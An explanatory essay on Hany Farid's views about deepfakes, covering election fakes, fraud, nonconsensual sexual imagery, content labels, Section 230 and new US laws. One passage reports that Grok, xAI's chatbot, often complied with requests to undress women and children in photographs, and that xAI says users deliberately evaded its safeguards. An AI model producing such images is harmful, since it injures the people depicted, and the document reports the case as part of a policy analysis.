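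The best-known American case is a robocall from January 2024. Thousands of New Hampshire Democrats heard a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, since his name was not on the ballot.

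The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the 2024 presidential election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'". In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of their examples from around the world were not meant to deceive, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted only 27 viral AI fakes across that year's British, French and European Parliament elections and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Such counts rely on fakes that became public, so they could miss fakes in phone calls and private messages.

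Laboratory studies haven't settled whether deepfakes are especially persuasive. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. They found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes persuade people more than other misinformation does, partly because many of the experiments never compared a deepfake with the same falsehood in writing. They conclude that alarm about deepfakes goes far beyond what the research has shown.

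Campaigns used much more AI in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements, on which $137 million had been spent by October 11, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Deepfaked celebrities also urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported that US intelligence attributed this effort to Russia.

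Voters who asked a chatbot to check a picture often got little help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own. All this shows that political fakes have become common and well funded, but not how many votes they moved.

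### News and war

Several of the most widely discussed fakes were crude, and some involved no AI:

- In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely after someone slowed it to about three-quarters of its normal speed so that she sounded drunk. It was a cheapfake, a misleading recording made with simple editing.
- In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials denied the story.
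- In March 2024 news agencies withdrew a family photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, after noticing clumsy edits. She said she had experimented with editing, and some people then dismissed her genuine video about her cancer diagnosis as a deepfake.
- In Ukraine, hackers placed the fake surrender by President Zelenskyy on a news website. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, report that Zelenskyy himself quickly debunked it. His government had warned people to expect such a video.
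- In October 2023, early in the Gaza war, Israel published a photograph of a burned child's body. A free online detector labelled it AI-generated, and many people called it a fake. Farid examined it and found no sign that it was.

The Pelosi video supports Farid's concern about manipulated media, but it doesn't support focusing on AI, since anyone with basic editing software could have made it. The Gaza photograph and the princess's video point to the opposite danger, that people reject something true.

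### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this second danger the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss a true recording as a deepfake. Farid told the Senate that it may be the most pernicious result of deepfakes.

His main example is a lawsuit against Tesla. In 2016 Elon Musk said on a recording that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. The family of a man who died in a Tesla sued and cited the remark. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for whatever they said in public. No judge tested President Trump's similar suggestion that pictures of the bombed school in Minab were AI-generated.

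In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works on voters. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal about a politician, and some then read a statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video.

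This is good evidence that false denials can benefit the people who make them, but it goes against the version of the idea that worries Farid most, in which people stop believing recordings. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, though, and viewers may be more willing to doubt a video now.

Twomey and colleagues found signs of such doubt in a sample of 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real footage fake, and some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The researchers selected tweets containing the word "deepfake", so their sample can't show how common these beliefs were. They also cite an experiment in which teaching people about deepfakes made them better at recognizing fakes but 9% worse at recognizing real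 videos. Farid's public warnings could have the same side effect.

Courts risk both accepting fake recordings and rejecting genuine ones. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness who knows a person's voice can authenticate a recording of it, which is normally enough for a jury to hear it. In their 2025 article, Rebecca Wexler, Barrington, Cooper and Farid argued that this is no longer reliable enough, because the voice study shows how easily a clone passes for the person. They wanted judges to be free to exclude such a recording even when a witness vouches for it. The change would make it harder to convict someone with a cloned voice, but it would also give a guilty defendant a better chance of keeping a genuine recording out. Whether it helped on balance would depend on how well judges could distinguish serious doubts about a recording from those raised just to exclude it.

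### Fraud

The evidence of harm is clearest for financial fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret payment and suspected a scam. He stopped doubting when he joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and he sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Farid also cites a British company that lost $243,000 to a cloned voice in 2019 and a bank that lost $35 million in 2020.

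*Supercharged Frauds and Scams* (Farid, 2025) describes FBI warnings about North Korean technology workers who hide their identities, sometimes with deepfakes, to get hired by American companies and earn money for the regime. Scammers also target private individuals. In 2023 a mother received a call from someone who sounded like her teenage daughter and said she had been kidnapped, and a scammer demanded $50,000. The mother called her husband and learned that their daughter was safe at home.

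It is much harder to say what share of fraud involves AI. Farid quotes an FBI total of 4.2 million fraud reports and $50.5 billion in losses since 2020, but that covers every kind of fraud, and the FBI says only that a growing share involves deepfakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that such crimes are well documented but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Farid's company sells protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want better figures.

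Farid has been a target himself. An attorney working with him on a sensitive case got a call about it that appeared to come from Farid's number and was in his voice. The attorney became suspicious and called Farid back, and the two agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. Farid and his wife also have a code word, for calls about an accident or a kidnapping.

A code word is probably his best advice to the public, because it works however good the clone is. But both people have to keep it secret and remember it under stress. Hanging up and calling back on a known number, which he also recommends, needs no preparation and would have exposed the caller in the kidnapping scam.

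### AI risk at large

Farid told Scientific American that he disagrees with both main camps of AI critics. He associates one with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the other with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who considers much of the excitement hype. Farid said that he doesn't "necessarily" think everyone will die, but that something is clearly changing the world. He gave little argument against either man and is mainly interested in harms that are already happening.

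Farid's account of how the technology works is closer to Marcus's. He calls a chatbot a "token tumbler" because it converts text into numerical tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. He considers this sophisticated autocomplete and attributes most of the apparent intelligence to the people who rate its answers during training.

The label fairly describes how a chatbot produces text, but it understates what the chatbot can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require long original arguments. Models did much harder mathematics later that year. Developers achieved this partly by letting models work through intermediate steps before answering and by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so human ratings are only part of the explanation. Bengio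 and colleagues also noted that the systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, which gives Farid's scepticism some support.

His own experience doesn't fit the label well either. He told the Senate that he uses generative AI almost daily, including to write and debug code, and that he could not recall another technology that had changed his work so dramatically. The label also doesn't address Hinton's fear, which is about what a very capable system might do, whether or not it works by predicting tokens.

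## What does he want companies and lawmakers to do?

Farid wants the makers of image generators to block abusive requests, check who their users are and label what their systems produce. He wants app stores, payment firms and web hosts to stop serving businesses that profit from abuse. He also wants people to be able to sue technology companies for harm the companies should have foreseen. In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (Farid, 2025), published in PNAS Nexus, he called for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that would leave room for creative uses. Many of these proposals respond to sexual images made without consent.

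### Sexual images

Nonconsensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual pictures, real or generated, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who made such pictures in 2017. Farid told the Senate in 2024 that a forger once needed thousands of photographs of a person to make them and now needed only one, so the danger had spread from film stars such as Scarlett Johansson to anyone with a single photo online.

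Farid cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350) said they were victims of NCII and 1.8% (about 290) said they had created it. He called the figures a lower bound, because many victims don't know that the pictures exist and many creators won't admit to making them. This is plausible, but careless answers can also inflate percentages this small.

He also asked for more resources for law enforcement rather than a new offence for AI-generated child-abuse images, because federal law already covers those that are "virtually indistinguishable" from a real child. He said child-exploitation reports to NCMEC rose from 132,000 in 2010 to 36 million in 2023. Since 2023, a small but growing number have concerned material that appears to be AI-generated. He fears that such material will overwhelm investigators and make abuse seem normal to offenders.

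Farid wants social networks to share a database of fingerprints of nonconsensual intimate images, even though hash matching, the method PhotoDNA uses, can't keep up with generated images. He told Scientific American that someone can make 100 more images in the 30 seconds after a service catches one. The database would help victims whose pictures keep reappearing, but it wouldn't help when a harasser keeps making new ones.

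### Image generators

Developers released the first text-to-image systems with very different degrees of caution. According to Farid's testimony, Google initially kept its system private, while OpenAI admitted a few thousand users and prohibited requests for nudity, violence or identifiable people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion openly with no such limits. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said users were responsible for whether they behaved ethically and legally, a position Farid called "spectacularly naive, cynical, or simply indifferent". Farid argued that one permissive company can make the others' caution largely irrelevant, because people who want to abuse the technology need only one generator.

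Farid also blamed academics. Researchers at Berkeley, where he then taught, had published pix2pix, a program that could turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one. Someone soon used it to build DeepNude, which altered photographs of women to make them appear naked. Farid said the researchers should have foreseen this, and he wants peer reviewers to consider safety before a paper is published.

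There is a good case for open release, and Farid accepts part of it. He told the senators that open software greatly benefits researchers. He and Bohacek, for example, could retrain Stable Diffusion on faces it had generated because Stability AI had published the model. An open model also lets a hospital or newspaper process sensitive pictures without sending them to another company. But a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and anyone running a copy can remove its filters. Farid's proposed safeguards would therefore work mainly on generators that companies run as a service.

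Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is one of those services. Farid criticized its weak limits in 2024, when users were making pictures of Kamala Harris embracing Donald Trump and of Mickey Mouse with a rifle. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok would also edit images and video, as Pfefferkorn (2026) recounts in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Users of his social network, X, began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did.

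The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million or more sexualized pictures of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI ran the system and could check every request, so the scandal is evidence for better filters but not an argument against open models.

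Farid's design has two filters. A language model checks the prompt and flags requests for NCII, CSAM or other illegal material. A second model checks the generated image, because an innocently worded prompt can still produce an abusive image. Both would make mistakes, and a filter strict enough to stop most attempts to undress people would probably also block some harmless swimwear and medical pictures.

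He would also make companies that run generators identify their customers, as banks do, so that users know they are not anonymous and investigators can find them. X took a small step towards this when it restricted some image features to paying users. Virginia's attorney general says people could still produce abusive images afterwards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Paying for an account is a much weaker check than showing identification, but even a full identity check would not stop people from making such images.

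Identity checks can help after abuse has happened. xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts for creating child-exploitation images and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). But law-abiding users lose their anonymity too, and the company holds their identity documents alongside everything they have asked it to draw.

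### Labels

Farid wants every AI generator to attach Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made. The signature is cryptographic, so software can detect later changes to the picture or the record. But the record is metadata stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites delete it.

The standard has two backups. One is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see. The other is a fingerprint calculated from the picture, which a checker can use to look up the missing record. Heavy editing can damage a watermark, and the fingerprint is useful only if someone stored it where the checker will look. A picture without credentials may therefore be a genuine photograph, a fake that has lost its label or the work of a generator that never used labels.

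Labels can also mislead. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* points out that viewers may take "altered" to mean "deceptive", although many phone cameras now have AI editing built in and a parody may deceive nobody. Labels are little help to victims of NCII, because the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. They are more useful to a news photographer who wants to show where a picture came from.

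The European Union's AI Act has required companies to label AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. Generators must mark their output in a form that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes must generally disclose that they are deepfakes.

### App stores, payment firms and hosts

Farid told Scientific American that removing pictures one at a time will not work and that governments should "go upstream" to the companies that abusive services depend on. He named the Apple and Google app stores, Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, and a "couple dozen" hosting companies. He had told the Senate that Pornhub, which hosted child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, and Backpage, which enabled sex trafficking, changed their behaviour because payment firms refused to serve them. Advertisers have similar power. Farid (2019) said in *Additional Questions for the Record*,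 his written answers to a House committee, that YouTube acted against child predators only after several advertising boycotts.

In July 2026, San Francisco demanded that Apple remove eight "nudify" apps, which generate nude pictures of real people, and that Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, the campaigner Sherman (2026) cited an estimate that the two companies had made $3.9 billion from such apps. She counts Grok among them, though, and people pay for Grok for many other reasons, so the figure is probably a poor measure of the market for nudify apps. She also cited a Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes.

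The main objection is that private companies would decide what people may publish. Farid conceded that pressure on hosts is "more fraught". His example was Cloudflare, a network company that at first refused to drop the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer after a counter-protester was murdered in Charlottesville in 2017, then ended the site's account. In his House testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), he noted that Facebook and YouTube already ban lawful pornography, so they can't call other removals an attack on free expression.

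That is a good answer for a social network, because someone banned from one can use another. It is weaker for card companies, because a business that Visa and MasterCard both refuse has few other ways to take payments. A cautious card company might also drop lawful adult sites to avoid trouble. Farid's proposal is safest when limited to apps that advertise undressing people in photos, because those apps have almost no legitimate use.

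### Lawsuits

Farid expects liability to protect people faster than new regulations would. He would let people sue any company that "knew or should have known" its product did harm, as they can sue makers of physical goods. Under the "should have known" standard, a company could not escape liability by choosing not to look. The maker of an app called Nudify would have no defence, but the maker of a general image editor could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

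Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what users post, is the obvious obstacle. Farid argues that it "most likely" does not cover generative AI, because the company's own system creates the picture or the chatbot's reply. The law's wording helps his argument, because it protects a service from liability for information someone else provided and counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it.

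Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that AI companies can't excuse defamation by saying a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote, because all human speech rearranges familiar words and people are still liable for it. Companies have a better argument about fake nudes, since the user supplies both the photograph and the instruction, but the model still has to invent the naked body.

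Lower courts have not settled the question:

- In 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal court in California found that Section 230 might not protect a platform whose AI tools help to write advertisements, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that the court was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage.
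- The same court had ruled in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. This is compatible with Farid's argument, because the posts were still written by users.
- In May 2025 a judge allowed a mother to sue Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reported. The companies had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, so the ruling supports suits over chatbots more than it supports Farid's reading of Section 230.
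- OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia that month. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors, and applied ordinary rules of fault.

The Georgia ruling also suggests that companies need not be held liable for every mistake under ordinary liability law. Farid's "should have known" test could similarly let a company avoid liability if it had taken sensible precautions.

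The lawsuits over Grok may provide a more direct test. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, sued xAI in January 2026 over pictures of her. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* discusses her case as a claim about a defective product. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into CSAM. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies Section 230 as a central issue in their case.

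Virginia and Oregon sued in November. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users, making weak protection "not a failure but a feature". Both states rely heavily on what the companies told consumers about safety. This may make Section 230 easier to avoid, since the companies made those statements themselves. The company replies that it prohibits non-consensual sexual images and that users deliberately evaded its safeguards.

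### Narrowing Section 230

Farid also wants Congress to reduce platforms' legal protection for users' posts. In 2019 he asked for "modest changes", and in 2024 for "some liability" to encourage companies to design safer services. He did not propose wording or list the harms for which platforms should lose protection.

He bases his case on what companies do when money is at stake. They remove pirated films effectively because copyright law requires it, and pornography because advertisers dislike it. He also calculated that Facebook had about one safety worker for every 60,000 users, compared with one police employee for every 200 residents of large American cities. The comparison isn't very informative, because software does much of a platform's screening and most users never post anything that needs a moderator.

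Some courts are already narrowing Section 230's protection. In August 2026 a New Mexico court held that it does not cover a platform's design, algorithms and features meant to keep people using it, according to a later instalment of Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. That month a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a judge's refusal to grant it immunity, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). A company that can't appeal such a refusal immediately may have to go to trial first, which gives it a reason to settle.

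Free-speech groups expect liability to make platforms remove too much. At a House hearing where Farid also testified, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, McSherry (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, warned that services without the resources to review every post would censor lawful ones, as when Craigslist closed its personal ads. A congressman asked Farid about this warning. Farid called this kind of argument "lazy" and replied that critics had said the same about PhotoDNA, which did not lead to over-removal.

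Farid's reply doesn't fully answer McSherry. PhotoDNA only matches pictures already confirmed as illegal, so companies that use it rarely face difficult decisions. A platform that could be sued over harassment or disinformation would face many, and deleting a doubtful post would usually be cheaper than defending it. Farid's point that much harmful material is clear-cut is stronger. A change to Section 230 limited to CSAM and NCII would avoid many of McSherry's hard cases.

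### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, whether real or generated, and requires platforms to remove it when a victim asks. Farid worked on early versions with the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron. He told Scientific American that it was "a pretty good law when it started" but "a terrible law on the way out".

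Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported picture and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*). The request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that the picture is nonconsensual, and contact details (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

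Farid objects that the 48-hour deadline is far too long for the internet, that victims still have to find the pictures themselves, and that the law does not hold the makers of nudify apps accountable. He also expects people to misuse the law because it has no penalty for false reports. This concern is close to McSherry's worry about over-removal. It conflicts with Farid's complaint about the deadline, because a shorter one would protect victims better but leave platforms less time to recognize false reports.

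The law's defenders value the right to demand removal. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, said that the public, "especially children, will have recourse against digital exploitation and extortion", according to the FTC (2026). This right helps victims whose requests platforms used to ignore. It helps less against a harasser who makes a slightly different picture each time, because platforms only have to remove identical copies.

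The FTC began by sending reminders and warnings to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X before the deadline, and it opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It has also advised companies to use hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, National Law Review reported.

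The FTC has also warned nudify services that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But in its letter, the agency faults them for not giving people a way to request the removal of pictures that appear on their sites. An app that follows this rule could still generate such pictures, so Farid's criticism remains valid.

### State laws

Minnesota has tried to close that gap with a law that, since August 1, 2026, has banned apps and websites that let users make sexualized pictures of real people without consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $500,000. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and could cover pictures of shirtless men or its picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. It calculated that 100,000 violations would cost $50 billion. The Justice Department supported xAI, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought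 some of the law's language went too far, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

In September, Judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce the law while the case continues, leaving the free-speech questions for later. He cited a study that counted about 3 million sexualized images, including roughly 23,000 of children, in the first 11 days after a social media site launched an AI editing tool. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines. The planned suspension supports both Farid's view that liability changes what companies do and his critics' view that companies may withdraw lawful uses along with abusive ones.

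Laws against election deepfakes have had more trouble in court. Farid told the Senate that new laws in California and Minnesota would soon face First Amendment challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other on free-speech grounds. X sued over Minnesota's law the same year. Farid prefers national rules coordinated with other countries, and he offered the online safety laws of Britain, Australia and the EU as models.
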